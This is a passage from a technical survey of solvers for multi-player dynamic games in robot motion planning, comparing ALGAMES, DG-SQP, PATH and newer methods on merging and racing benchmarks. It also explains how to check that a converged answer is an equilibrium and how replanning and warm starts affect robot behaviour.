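These ranges account only for chance in which starts were drawn, and they hold only for starts drawn in the same way. The choice of first guess can change the results considerably. *An α-potential linear approximation for LQ differential games* (2026) applies Newton's method to LQ games from three different first guesses and counts an answer as invalid if the method didn't converge or reached an inadmissible point. The share of invalid answers was 7.90% with a guess that ignores the game, 3.79% with a second guess, and 1.48% with a guess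 from a simplified version of the game. Likewise, the hallway study's interval doesn't apply to other kinds of starts, for example those in which everyone first walks straight ahead.

### Three cars at a ramp

In their 2021 study of ALGAMES, Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested the solver on a road with hard boundaries, where a car has to merge from a ramp between two others. For each of 1,000 runs, they shifted the cars by up to 1 m, changed their speeds by up to 3% and turned them by up to 2.5 degrees. The first guess was always that the cars roll on without any control input. A run counted as a success if the plan met the limits to within 0.001 and the errors in the first-order conditions and dynamics added up to less than 0.01.

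ALGAMES succeeded in 995 of 1,000 runs and the iterative LQ solver in 997 of 1,000. This difference is too small to rank the two solvers, since it could easily be due to chance. The tests also differed, because the iterative LQ solver only had to meet the limits.

ALGAMES typically failed when the first guess had one car driving through another. A shift of 1 m or a 3% change in speed probably seldom creates such a collision in a guess that had none, so a test with larger differences in speed and spacing could give a much higher failure rate than 0.5%.

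The timings are now history, since both the code and the computers have changed. In the 1,000 merges, ALGAMES averaged 110 milliseconds and 9 iterations, and the iterative LQ solver 350 milliseconds and 41 iterations. In a separate set of 100 runs per scenario, the gap depended heavily on the game:

| Game, 2021 timings | ALGAMES | Iterative LQ |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, three cars | 89 ms | 197 ms |
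| Merge, four cars | 860 ms | 705 ms |
| Intersection, two players | 50 ms | 752 ms |
| Intersection, three players | 116 ms | 362 ms |
| Intersection, four players | 509 ms | 1,905 ms |

The iterative LQ solver was slowest relative to ALGAMES at the two-player intersection, where it needed the larger penalty weight. Its speed therefore depends partly on how Le Cleac'h and colleagues tuned it, whereas they used the same ALGAMES settings throughout.

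### Racing around bends

In 2022, Zhu and Borrelli recreated the ramp merge as closely as they could, and DG-SQP converged in 99.3% of 1,000 runs. They also tested DG-SQP and ALGAMES on a race between two cars, where each car's cost function rewards progress and being ahead. The tests used bends of 45, 75 and 90 degrees and horizons of 10 to 25 steps of 0.1 seconds, with 200 random starting states for each of the 12 combinations. The first guess came from a simple controller that kept each car at its starting speed and distance from the centre line. A run counted as converged if it satisfied the KKT conditions to within 0.001 in at most 50 iterations.

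| Horizon | 45° bend: DG-SQP / ALGAMES | 75° bend: DG-SQP / ALGAMES | 90° bend: DG-SQP / ALGAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 200 / 200 | 200 / 200 | 200 / 198 |
| 15 steps | 199 / 199 | 199 / 192 | 197 / 193 |
| 20 steps | 199 / 189 | 195 / 180 | 193 / 167 |
| 25 steps | 185 / 172 | 169 / 136 | 172 / 142 |

Both solvers converge in almost every one-second game. They fail more often as the horizon grows and, usually, as the bend tightens, and the failure rate rises faster for ALGAMES.

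All 92 of DG-SQP's failures in the table reached the iteration limit. A higher limit might have let some of them converge, but Zhu and Borrelli saw many of these runs oscillating, and more iterations would not obviously help those. ALGAMES diverged in 158 of its 232 failures. Most of DG-SQP's failed plans still respected the collision and track limits, whereas most of ALGAMES's did not, so DG-SQP's failures are preferable when a car has to act on whatever the solver returns.

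On a complete racetrack with a 15-step horizon, DG-SQP solved 814 of 1,000 games and ALGAMES solved 618. Zhu and Borrelli call this a 31.7% improvement, which is relative to ALGAMES's success rate; the difference is about 20 percentage points. (Their breakdown of DG-SQP's failures adds up to 198 instead of 186, but the discrepancy is too small to change the comparison.) DG-SQP had solved 197 of 200 games on the 90-degree bend with the same horizon, so moving to a whole track raised its failure rate from 1.5% to 18.6%. Most of the failures were in the sharpest corners.

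The gap between the solvers is far too large to be due to chance, but Zhu and Borrelli wrote their own Python version of ALGAMES, which may not behave exactly like the original. For the merge, they compared DG-SQP with the published 99.5% and reported no run of their own version, which would have shown whether the two versions behave alike. It is easy to introduce errors when reimplementing a solver from a paper. For example, the formula for the closeness penalty printed in the 2021 paper grows when the cars move apart, presumably because of a sign error.

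Zhu and Borrelli published no success rate for one harder variant, in which the car in front has an extra incentive to block the car behind. This makes the players' costs more different. Over 200 runs on the 90-degree bend, the median size of the largest slope at the end was 0.0009, just under the tolerance of 0.001. At least half the runs therefore met this condition, but we can't tell from the median how many of the rest did. Without the new merit function and the relaxed steps, the median was 19.8, so most runs failed.

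### How the track model changed the rate

In 2024, Zhu and Borrelli compared a later version of DG-SQP with the PATH solver. They formulated each racing game in two ways, and the choice of formulation mattered more than the choice of solver.

The first way describes a car by its distance s along the track's centre line and its sideways offset e from that line. Progress is then s, and the track limits are simple bounds on e. But the rate of progress is the car's speed along the track divided by 1 − eκ, where κ is the curvature, or one over the radius of the bend. On a bend with a radius of 1 m, if the car is 0.5 m to the inside of the centre line, the denominator is 0.5 and s grows twice as fast as the car moves. At 0.9 m, s grows ten times as fast, and at the centre of the bend the formula divides by zero. The solver's trial plans may come close to that point even if the final plan stays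 well away from it.

The second way keeps the car's ordinary x and y coordinates and adds a marker that slides along the centre line. Each player also chooses their marker's speed, and a heavy penalty keeps the marker level with the car. The cost rewards the marker's progress instead of the car's. This removes the division by zero but changes the game slightly, because a player can gain a little by letting the marker run ahead.

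The first test used an L-shaped track, a simple model of a small remote-controlled car, a tolerance of 0.0001, and 500 random starts for each horizon. With a 25-step horizon, DG-SQP solved over 85% of the games written with the marker. Zhu and Borrelli report that this is about 87 times its success rate on the exact version, which implies roughly five successes in 500. PATH also did better with the marker at the longer horizons, but at 25 steps it solved only about a sixth as many games as DG-SQP.

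With a more detailed car model that included tyre forces, DG-SQP still solved over three times as many 25-step games with the marker as without it, but PATH's success rate with the marker dropped sharply. In one of its failures, PATH started from a guess that respected all the limits but returned a plan that did not. On the first hairpin of the Formula 1 track in Austin, with a full-size car, DG-SQP solved 77 of 100 games with the marker, more than three times as many as PATH.

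The marker version is a different game, so its solutions need to be compared with those of the exact game. Zhu and Borrelli did this for the detailed model with a 15-step horizon. On the exact game, DG-SQP and PATH mostly gave the same answer, with a median normalised squared difference in the controls of 0.00001. Between the exact and marker versions, the median difference was 0.03. In all the examples they plotted, the same car was ahead at the end in both versions. But the comparison covers only starts from which DG-SQP solved both versions, so it leaves out the games for which the marker was most needed.

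It is also hard to say how well PATH could have done, because much of DG-SQP's success came from well-chosen regularisation settings, and Zhu and Borrelli describe no similar search for PATH. PATH is faster, though. Some of DG-SQP's successful runs at Austin took up to two minutes in 2024, which Zhu and Borrelli attribute partly to Python and partly to the quadratic program it solves at each iteration.

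The table sets DG-SQP's failure counts beside their 95% intervals. The version, the tolerance and the costs differ between the two years.

| Test of DG-SQP | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp merge, 2022 | 7 of 1,000 | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| 90° bend, 15 steps, 2022 | 3 of 200 | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| 90° bend, 25 steps, 2022 | 28 of 200 | 10% to 20% |
| Whole racetrack, 15 steps, 2022 | 186 of 1,000 | 16% to 21% |
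| Austin hairpin with marker, 25 steps, 2024 | 23 of 100 | 15% to 32% |
| L-shaped track without marker, 25 steps, 2024 | about 495 of 500 | 98% to 99.7% |

Every interval is narrow compared with the difference between the first and last rows. More random starts would make each row's estimate more precise, but would not help predict the failure rate on a new track.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

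More recent papers have retested the same solvers, though each comes from a group presenting its own new method. *A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) reuses a sharp corner of the Austin track. DG-SQP converged from 72% of the starting conditions, close to the 77% its developers found. The new solver, FALCON, converged from all of them. ALGAMES did not converge by the same standard, but the test used Zhu and Borrelli's Python version, so the evidence from both comparisons that ALGAMES struggles with racing depends on a single re-implementation.

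*A Data Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps* (2026) compares several solvers on the same 1,200 starting conditions for two interacting players. Iterated best response had the highest success rate and the lowest median run time, even though it can diverge in a small game with one equilibrium. Le Cleac'h and colleagues had found ALGAMES four to ten times faster than iterated best response in a game where the players interact through collision penalties. The two results needn't conflict, because the speed of iterated best response depends on how strongly the players' choices affect each other.

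Testing every solver from the same starts is good practice because no solver gets an easier set. But the 2026 comparison calculates run times and iteration counts from successful runs only. A solver that fails on the hardest starts can therefore look faster than one that succeeds on them, because those starts drop out of its averages.

Some comparisons omit success rates. Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, compared their own solver with DG-SQP, ALGAMES and PATH on the three-car ramp merge and on a crosswalk with one car and one pedestrian. Their solver averaged 0.039 seconds on a 30-step merge, about a tenth of the next fastest time listed. It turns the limits into penalties, and its trajectories differ slightly from the reference solution. Each random sample was five games in a row, with each solve starting from the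 previous answer. This is closer to how a robot would use the solver, but easier than starting afresh.

In their table, one of the other solvers has a mean time of 0.027 seconds on a 10-step crosswalk game, with a standard deviation of 0.227 seconds. Times cannot be negative, so a spread that large must come from a few runs that took many times longer than the rest. These figures don't show whether those runs ended in a solution.

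Leaving out unconverged runs can make a solver's results look better. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026), 93–94% of the players in converged runs could not lower their own cost by more than 1% by changing only their own plan, but the share was 86–89% when unconverged runs were included. Convergence rates can also overstate a solver's success, since Zhang and Tsiotras found in their 2026 merging and intersection benchmarks that many converged points fail a curvature test.

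## How can one check that a converged answer is an equilibrium?

If each player's problem is convex in its own strategy, a converged answer needs no further check. *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) notes that any plan satisfying the stacked KKT conditions is then a generalized Nash equilibrium. Driving games rarely meet this condition, because keeping a minimum distance rules out a disc around the other car, and the space outside a disc isn't convex. In those games a KKT point may not be an equilibrium. One can test it by measuring the curvature of each player's problem at that point, or by re-optimising one player's strategy while holding the others fixed.

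### Curvature along an active limit

Without limits, one checks whether each player's cost curves upward in that player's own controls. When a limit is active, the player can't move across it, so the check covers only directions along it. If the limit is curved, the check must also include the second-order change in cost from following the curve.

Suppose a pedestrian wants to reach a spot 2 m beyond someone who is standing still, and must stay at least 1 m from that person. With the person at the origin and the pedestrian at p, the cost is ½‖p − (2, 0)‖² and the limit is 1 − ‖p‖² ≤ 0. At p = (−1, 0), right in front of the person, the KKT conditions hold with a multiplier of 1.5. The cost has curvature 1 in every direction, but the second-order test uses the Lagrangian, which adds the limit weighted by its multiplier and has curvature 1 − 2 × 1.5 = −2. This includes the sideways direction,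 the only one along the limit. The point is therefore not a local minimum, since the pedestrian can get closer to the target by sliding sideways around the circle.

In general, let Hᵢ be the matrix of second derivatives of player i's Lagrangian in that player's own states and controls. Let the rows of Aᵢ be the gradients of the player's dynamics equations and active limits. The second-order condition is

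pᵀHᵢp > 0 for every nonzero p with Aᵢp = 0.

If this condition holds for every player at a KKT point, the point is a strict local generalized equilibrium. Zhu and Borrelli assume the condition in their convergence proof for DG-SQP and note that one can verify it afterwards, but the solver reports success based only on the KKT tolerances.

### Counting the signs of the pivots

Testing the condition directly requires a basis for the directions p with Aᵢp = 0, which takes a lot of computation over a long horizon. In their inertia-corrected solver of September 2026, Zhang and Tsiotras instead use each player's KKT matrix, whose upper rows are (Hᵢ, Aᵢᵀ) and lower rows are (Aᵢ, 0).

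Suppose the player has d variables and t active equations, and the rows of Aᵢ are independent. Each equation contributes one positive and one negative eigenvalue to the KKT matrix. The other d − t eigenvalues have the same signs as the curvature along the limits. So the second-order condition holds exactly when the matrix has d positive and t negative eigenvalues.

Nobody has to compute the eigenvalues to count them. One factors the matrix as LDLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and D is diagonal. The entries of D are called pivots, and by a theorem known as Sylvester's law of inertia they have the same numbers of positive, negative and zero values as the eigenvalues. (Some matrices need a few two-by-two blocks in D, whose signs are just as easy to count.)

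For the pedestrian in front of the other person, the KKT matrix has rows (−2, 0, 2), (0, −2, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and its pivots are −2, −2 and 2. With two variables and one active limit, the test requires two positive pivots and one negative, so the point fails. If the target were only 0.5 m beyond the person, the pedestrian would do best to stop at (1, 0). The multiplier there is 0.25 and the pivots are 0.5, 0.5 and −8, so the point passes.

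A car with four states and two controls over 20 steps has 120 variables and 80 dynamics equations. Its matrix needs 120 positive and 80 negative pivots, plus one more negative pivot for each active collision limit. Factorising the matrix takes most of the computation, but it is fast because most entries are zero.

### What a pass or a failure means

Passing the check certifies a strict local open-loop equilibrium only if the rows of Aᵢ are independent and every active limit has a strictly positive multiplier. Zhang and Tsiotras state both assumptions, but their published algorithm doesn't test the multipliers.

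The corridor game shows that the test can accept a point that is not an equilibrium when the multipliers are zero. Suppose the two people must each keep to their own half, so that a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0. At (0, 0), where they walk straight at each other, both limits hold with equality and both multipliers are zero. If the solver counts these limits as active, each person's KKT matrix has pivots −1 and 1, which is the required count for one variable and one limit. The collision then passes the test, although either person could lower their cost from 2 to 1.69 by stepping aside within their own half.

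Negative multipliers cause the same error. The false solution that RD3G's stopping test accepts is at (−0.5, 0.5), with both multipliers at −0.5. Its pivots are 1 and −1 for each player, so it passes the pivot check too. A solver can exclude both cases by requiring every active multiplier to exceed a small positive threshold.

Failing the pivot check doesn't always disprove an equilibrium. The cost u⁴ has a strict minimum at 0, where its only pivot is zero. Two active limits with the same gradient also produce a zero pivot, even at an equilibrium. But if the active limits have linearly independent gradients and positive multipliers, too many negative pivots prove that some player can do better nearby.

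The test also doesn't show that an equilibrium is isolated, since Betty and Sue's game passes it at every point on its line of equilibria. Ratliff and colleagues prove for games without constraints that if the joint Jacobian is also invertible, there is no other equilibrium nearby, and a small smooth change in the costs moves the equilibrium only slightly. This is useful when an engineer has estimated the costs from data. *Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums* (2026) gives a similar result for games with constraints. Its own second-order condition guarantees a local equilibrium and, with a further condition, ensures that the solution changes at most in proportion to the change in the game's parameters.

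### Re-optimising one player at a time

A more direct check, based on the definition of an equilibrium, is to hold everyone else's controls fixed, solve player i's control problem again, and see how much player i gains. The *NashOpt* documentation suggests comparing either the old and new plans or their costs. Comparing costs is safer, since a player may have several equally good plans.

*CorleoneGame* (Sager, Plate and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into a solver for a library of 25 open-loop games from biology. In one of them, a tree schedules the defence of its leaves while an insect schedules when its eggs hatch. The players respond in turn, and after each round the solver checks the joint plan by solving one control problem per player. All of these problems use the same completed plan, because a player who moved early in the round was responding to plans that the others have since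 changed.

A plan passes if no player can gain more than 2 × 10⁻⁵ in scaled cost and no player exceeds its limits by more than 10⁻⁶ in total. All 25 games passed, whether the controls could change 10 times or 40. The largest remaining gain was 1.96 × 10⁻⁵, just under the tolerance, as expected from a solver that stops as soon as a plan passes.

The gain a player could make by switching to its best response is a better measure than the change between successive plans, because it doesn't shrink just because the steps are short. When the tree and the insect each moved halfway to their best response in each round, the tree's possible gain swung between about 0.01 and 0.05 for 200 rounds. When they moved a fifth of the way, it fell below the tolerance in 40 rounds. But the plan can still have a moderate error when the gain is small, since the gain grows with the square of the distance from the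 best response. For a player whose cost has curvature 1, a gain of 2 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to an error of about 0.006 in the control.

The main weakness is that the re-optimisation is a local search. Any gain it finds is real, so a large gain disproves the equilibrium, but the search may miss a better plan. Sager and colleagues run one local solve from one start per player and say that their results do not certify an exact equilibrium in continuous time. If each player's problem is convex, a local search finds the global optimum, and the check certifies an ε-Nash equilibrium for the chosen time grid.

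The starting point of the search matters. At (0, 0) in the corridor, the slope is zero, so a gradient-based search that starts from the candidate itself stops at once and reports no gain. The table compares the checks on the first person in the corridor game, the version where each person keeps to their own half, and the version with an alcove at an offset of 5, where the first person's cost drops to 0.3.

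| Candidate | Pivot test | Search from the candidate | Search from elsewhere | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Fails | No gain | Gain of 0.31 from a = 0.1 | Not an equilibrium |
| (0, 0), each keeps to own half | Passes | No gain | Gain of 0.31 from a = 0.1 | Not an equilibrium |
| (0.833, −0.833) | Passes | No gain | No gain | Global equilibrium |
| (0.833, −0.833), with alcove | Passes | No gain | Gain of 0.55 from a = 5 | Local equilibrium only |

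Starting the solver from a slightly perturbed point would have exposed both false points. But finding the alcove requires a start far from the candidate, and in a game with hundreds of variables nobody knows in advance where to start.

### Checking feedback strategies

For feedback strategies, a deviation at one step changes what all players do later. Laine and colleagues give a sufficient condition that accounts for this. It applies to a trajectory that satisfies the exact first-order feedback conditions. One player's control is changed slightly at one step, after which the states follow the linearised dynamics and the controls follow the slopes of the players' strategies. The trajectory is a local feedback equilibrium if, for every player and every step, the player's Lagrangian, summed to the end of the game, curves upward for every such change.

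The condition is stricter than necessary, as Laine and colleagues acknowledge, because it also applies to directions that active limits rule out. A player standing against a wall could fail the condition at an equilibrium if their cost curves downward only towards and away from the wall.

A bigger obstacle is that the condition uses the exact slopes of the rules and also their second derivatives, because its Lagrangian contains the rules. Computing these requires ever-higher derivatives, which is why Laine and colleagues turned to quasi-gradients. In LQ games with only equality constraints, the check is easy because it is enough that every player's cost matrices for states and for controls are positive semidefinite and that the block for the player's own controls is positive definite.

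A check that uses the solver's approximate rules can pass a point that is not an equilibrium. In the game with three players who move in turn, the iterative LQ solver converges to u = v = −5, which is not a feedback equilibrium. When player 2 follows the solver's computed rule, player 1's cost has slope 0 and curvature 2 at u = −5, so the point passes. With player 2's true rule, the slope is −2.5, so the exact first-order condition fails. No curvature test on the approximate rules can detect this failure.

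### Inertia correction

A solver can also use the pivot test during the run to avoid false points, instead of only flagging them at the end. The inertia-corrected solver uses it to decide which players' curvature needs a shift ε and how large ε must be. Close to a good equilibrium, every player passes the test, so the solver applies no shift and takes Newton steps.

Zhang and Tsiotras prove that the correction repels certain false points. Suppose that the players don't affect each other near the false point and that one player's curvature along the limits is ν < 0. A full corrected step then multiplies the error in that direction by

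ε/(ν + ε),

which is above 1, because ε is large enough to make ν + ε positive. With ν = −1 and ε = 1.01 the error grows 101-fold. The theorem says that the repulsion survives if the coupling between players is small enough, but doesn't say how small.

Suppose that at a stationary point of a two-player game, both players have own-curvature −1 and the joint Jacobian has rows (−1, k) and (k, −1). Adding the smallest shift, just above 1, to the diagonal changes the rows to roughly (0, k) and (k, 0). Each full step then multiplies the error along (1, −1) by −1/k and the error along (1, 1) by 1/k. The point therefore repels the iterates if k is below 1, the size of the own-curvature, and attracts them if k is above 1.

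In the corridor example, k is 2, so the smallest shift leads to the collision. Any shift above 1.5 would have made the collision point repel the iterates. On merging games, Zhang and Tsiotras compared their search with the usual method of multiplying the shift by ten. Their search generally reduced the KKT residual in fewer iterations. They didn't report which method reached an equilibrium more often, and the corridor example suggests that either could do better.

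### Curvature surgery

CPS, the interior-point solver by the same two researchers, changes the joint Jacobian instead of each player's block. Zhang and Tsiotras call the method curvature surgery. It splits the joint Jacobian into a symmetric part S and a skew part A, factors S as LDLᵀ, and replaces every pivot with its absolute value to get a positive definite matrix S′. It then computes the step using S′ + A.

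One theorem shows that the resulting step goes downhill in a particular sense. If we multiply each player's slope by that player's own move and add up the products, the total is negative. Some players' own moves may still raise their costs. The other theorem gives a condition under which a false point repels the solver when the steps are small. For some unit eigenvector v of the solver's linearised update,

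−vᵀSv > ‖A‖²/λ,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of S′. (If limits are active, all the matrices refer to directions along them. For complex v, the transpose is a conjugate transpose.) The left side measures how strongly the joint matrix curves downward along v, and the right side measures how much rotation there is to hold the solver in place. Zhang and Tsiotras compare it to mechanics, where spinning can stabilise an otherwise unstable equilibrium.

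At (0, 0) in the corridor, A is zero and the pivots of S are −1 and 3. Replacing them with 1 and 3 gives S′ the rows (1, −2) and (−2, 7). A full step then doubles the error along (1, 0) and removes the error along (2, 1), so (0, 0) is a repelling point. From (0.01, −0.01), the next plan is about (0.06, 0). Only the first person steps aside, because the factorisation starts with that person's row. If we reversed the numbering, only the other person would step aside.

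The full CPS algorithm would still not move away from (0, 0), however. The corridor has no limits or dynamics to violate, so the algorithm's filter accepts only steps that reduce the players' total slope. The slopes are zero at (0, 0), so they have to grow on the way out. Here the total would rise from 0.06 to 0.18, and shorter steps would raise it as well. The line search would fail, and the run would end without converging, which is better than returning a false answer but still doesn't find an equilibrium.

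The next table gives the largest factor by which one full step, without line search, multiplies a small error near a stationary point. A factor below 1 means that the solver converges to the point. In the leaflet game, the second person wants to meet the first, who wants to avoid the meeting.

| Point and rows of the joint Jacobian | Equilibrium? | Newton | Smallest shift | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
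| Corridor at (0, 0): (−1, 2), (2, −1) | No | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Same with weak coupling: (−1, 0.5), (0.5, −1) | No | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaflet game at (0, 0): (−1, 2), (−2, 3) | No | 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Both coupling terms +1.5ab: (1, 1.5), (1.5, 1) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the leaflet game the skew part is strong, and both corrected solvers still converge to the false point, though more slowly than Newton's method. In the last row, each player's own-curvature is 1, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium, but S has a negative eigenvalue and surgery drives the solver away from it. Inertia correction doesn't have this problem.

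### The 2026 benchmarks

Zhang and Tsiotras tested inertia correction on a highway merge game and a game at an intersection without traffic lights, using two to eight cars, a horizon of 20 steps and 100 random trials. Their optimality rate is the share of converged runs that pass the pivot test, so it excludes runs that never met the KKT tolerance.

Without the correction, converged runs often failed the test, particularly with more cars. The correction raised the pass rate considerably. Zhang and Tsiotras plot the rates from a single start but don't state the numbers. The check and the correction added a little time in the merging games and almost none at the intersection.

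They attribute the low single-start rates in the merging games partly to the first guess, so they reran the corrected solver from up to ten random guesses and kept the first answer that met the KKT tolerance and passed the test. This gave a certified answer in 100% of cases with two to seven cars and 98% with eight. With 100 trials, those figures are compatible with true failure rates of up to about 3% and 7%. We can infer little from them about a single run, because if guesses succeeded independently with the same probability, a one-in-three chance for each would be enough to reach 98% within ten tries.

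The companion study of CPS reports convergence and optimality rates separately, again for 100 random merging scenarios with two to eight cars and 20 steps. Both rates fell as the number of cars rose. Curvature surgery lowered the convergence rate slightly but raised the optimality rate significantly. The study shows these results, too, only as curves.

A higher pass rate among converged runs needn't mean more good answers. If 90 of 100 runs converge and 45 pass, the pass rate is 50%. If a correction only stopped 30 of the 45 failing runs from converging, the same 45 would pass out of 60, and the pass rate would rise to 75%. The comparison should use the share of *all* runs that pass, which stays at 45% in this example. Zhang and Tsiotras state that this share also rose with surgery, so the correction did redirect some runs to genuine equilibria.

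The merging games are also an easy test of the theory. As in DG-SQP's racing tests, the term meant to make the cars compete depends on the other cars' positions, which a car's own controls don't affect. In the CPS version, where all cars share the same multipliers, the joint Jacobian is therefore symmetric and A is zero. So the benchmark never tests surgery in games with strong rotation, where it may fail according to the theorem.

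Both studies are by the same two researchers, who measured pass rates only for their own solvers. They compared the inertia-corrected solver's run time with those of ALGAMES and the iterative LQ solver but didn't report how often the other two solvers' answers pass the pivot test.

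## What happens when a robot solves the game again several times a second?

A plan from a game solver soon goes out of date because the other players rarely act exactly as predicted. Robots therefore use the solvers in a receding horizon. They solve the game over the next few seconds, carry out the first part of the plan, observe where everyone is, and solve again over a window that has moved forward. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues ran this loop on a small wheeled robot that shared a room with two people. The robot planned 10 seconds ahead and replaced its plan every 0.25 seconds.

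Each solve usually starts from the previous answer, a technique called warm starting. Little changes in a quarter of a second, so the old plan tends to be close to the new solution, and a local solver needs few iterations to reach it. In a three-player navigation game, Peters and colleagues measured about 50 milliseconds for a solve from scratch and just under 2 milliseconds for a warm-started one.

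Replanning lets an open-loop solver react to the state, but it doesn't turn the result into a feedback equilibrium. In the two-step game, where two players push x towards zero, the players could solve the open-loop game again at every step, always looking two steps ahead. Each push would then be the first push of a new open-loop plan, and it would still differ slightly from the feedback push, because each solve still treats the other player's later pushes as independent of x.

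### How replanning hides a bad plan

Suppose that the solver in the two-step game always stops too early and returns pushes that are 20% too small. With a new plan at every step, exact feedback pushes take x from 18 to 4, 0.89 and 0.20. The weak pushes take it from 18 to 6.8, 2.6 and 0.97, and to 0.14 after five steps. Someone who looked only at where x ended up would hardly notice that every one of the weak plans was wrong.

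Solving the game repeatedly can make up for incomplete solves. A solver that runs out of time can resume from its last plan at the next update, so progress carries over. If each pass closes a tenth of the remaining gap to a solution and there is time for only one pass per update, the gap roughly halves in seven updates, as long as the game changes slowly. An error in the ninth second of a plan also does no harm if a later solve removes it before the robot gets there. For the same reasons, a robot's good behavior is weak evidence that any single solve converged.

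### How a warm start locks in a bad plan

A solver that starts near an equilibrium usually returns to it, even when a better one exists. In the corridor game, two people walking towards each other choose sideways offsets a and b. Say the solver has settled on "pass right", at (−0.833, 0.833). Then the people approach their doors, and the first would now like to be at 0.5 and the second at −0.5:

J₁ = (a − 0.5)²/2 + 2exp(−(a−b)²/2) and J₂ = (b + 0.5)²/2 + 2exp(−(a−b)²/2).

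| Newton's method starts from | Where it ends | Cost to each person |
|---|---|---|
| The last plan, (−0.833, 0.833) | (−0.63, 0.63) | 1.54 |
| Each person's preferred offset, (0.5, −0.5) | (1.02, −1.02) | 0.39 |

Both end points are equilibria. The warm-started run converges in about three steps, and its result would pass both the curvature test and the check that re-optimises one player at a time. Yet each person's cost is four times what it needs to be. Neither person can fix this alone. If the first person moved to 1.02 while the second stayed at 0.63, the first person's cost would rise from 1.54 to 1.99.

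Zhang and Tsiotras avoid warm starts for this reason when they run CPS, their interior-point solver, on miniature race cars. They write that reusing the last plan is common with a single robot but often leads to poor local optima in crowded games. For example, a warm-started solver may keep planning to close the gap to a rival car when it should plan a way around. Their planner runs two solvers at the same time. One starts from a guess in which no car steers or accelerates, and the other from a simulated path-following controller that ignores obstacles, much like the second row of the table. Their restart tests in simulation suggested that the initial guess was the main limit.

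Le Cleac'h and colleagues see the same tendency as an advantage. ALGAMES, their augmented Lagrangian solver, typically converges to the equilibrium closest to its initial guess, which keeps successive plans from jumping between equilibria. A car whose plan switched who goes first at every update would be hard for others to predict. Solving from two fresh starts gives up some of that steadiness, and Zhang and Tsiotras don't report how often their chosen plan switched.

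### When two solvers pick different equilibria

So far, one solver has planned for all the players. If each player runs its own solver, the solvers can all converge, but to different equilibria. In the original corridor game, the two people meet at 0.833 when one plans for "pass left" and the other for "pass right". Each solver's KKT residual is zero, but the two people's combined actions are not an equilibrium, because either person could lower their own cost by 1.5 by crossing to the other side alone.

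Solving again may not help. If each person sees the other at 0.833 and plays the best reply to that, both cross to −0.833 and meet again. They keep switching sides this way unless one of them moves first.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested this with two merging cars, each running its own copy of ALGAMES. The cars started from very different first guesses. In a third of 100 runs, their initial predictions clearly differed, but this soon fell to 2 runs. In one example, each car planned to let the other go first, and 0.2 seconds later they agreed. Le Cleac'h and colleagues explain that one of the two equilibria can become infeasible as the cars move, because of control limits or the edges of the road.

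In the remaining cases, each car's plan stayed fairly constant, so there was no sign that more replanning would have resolved them. With two cases in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. The rate also depends on the guesses, which Le Cleac'h and colleagues chose to provoke disagreement.

### Inferring which equilibrium the others follow

Peters and colleagues have the robot work out which equilibrium the people around it are following. They assume that the people have already agreed among themselves, and leave it to the robot to adapt. The method resembles a particle filter, which keeps many weighted guesses about something hidden and reweights them as observations arrive:

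1. Before moving, the robot solves the game from 50 random first guesses, which gives it a sample of equilibria.
2. At each step of 0.1 seconds, it updates every sampled solution with a warm-started solve and predicts the next state from it.
3. It multiplies each sample's weight by the probability of the state it then observes, using a normal distribution around the prediction with variance 0.1.
4. It merges samples that have become the same solution, and plays its own part in the one with the largest weight.

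Suppose two equilibria predict walking speeds for a person that differ by 0.2 m/s, and the person's observed speed matches the first prediction. That observation multiplies the odds of the first equilibrium over the second by exp(0.2²/0.2), or about 1.2. Ten such observations, made over one second, multiply the odds by about 7.

Peters and colleagues found eight kinds of solution for three players crossing an open space. In two, everyone circles the middle in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and these have the lowest cost for all three players. In the other six, the players pass through one after another, in a different order in each.

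The first test covered prediction alone, in 100 simulations where the robot only watched. Compared with a baseline that predicted from a randomly chosen equilibrium, inference clearly reduced the error in the middle of the 10-second window, when the players sort out who goes where. The baseline also did well at both ends of the window, because both methods knew the players' current positions and goals.

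In another 100 simulations that included the robot, inference lowered the cost for the robot and the other players. With five players and 150 samples, the robot benefited even more from inference, but a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average on a single thread, far too slow for steps of 0.1 seconds.

The people in these tests were simulated and followed equilibria of the same game the robot solved, so the robot knew their costs exactly and only had to infer which equilibrium they had picked. Real people may have other costs, or may change their minds partway through. The robot also can't infer an equilibrium that none of its random guesses led to. Peters and colleagues left a study with human participants to future work.

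### Planning for several possibilities at once

Playing the most likely equilibrium can work badly when the evidence is nearly even. A contingency game lets the robot delay committing to one possibility. The robot computes a plan for each possibility, but all the plans must share controls until a branching time, after which the robot is assumed to know which possibility is real. It minimises its expected cost over the possibilities, using their current probabilities. The other players solve an ordinary game within each possibility.

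In a small example, a robot starts at 0 and makes two moves, each with a cost equal to its square. It must end at +1 if a person goes one way and at −1 if the person goes the other way, and it learns which only after the first move. If p is the probability of the first case, the best first move is p − ½. The robot stays at 0 when p = 0.5, moves 0.4 when p = 0.9, and moves the full 0.5 only when it is certain. At p = 0.6, its expected cost is 0.98, compared with 1.30 if it acts as though the more likely case were certain.

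Schweppe and Schmuck (2025) use contingency games as the lower layer of a robot controller. The upper layer is a graph of the actions open to each player, such as staying in a region or leaving it, and it supplies the possibilities for the contingency game. Each possibility is a different goal with its own costs, whereas Peters and colleagues deal with several equilibria of one game. If the game for a single goal has two equilibria, the ambiguity between them remains.

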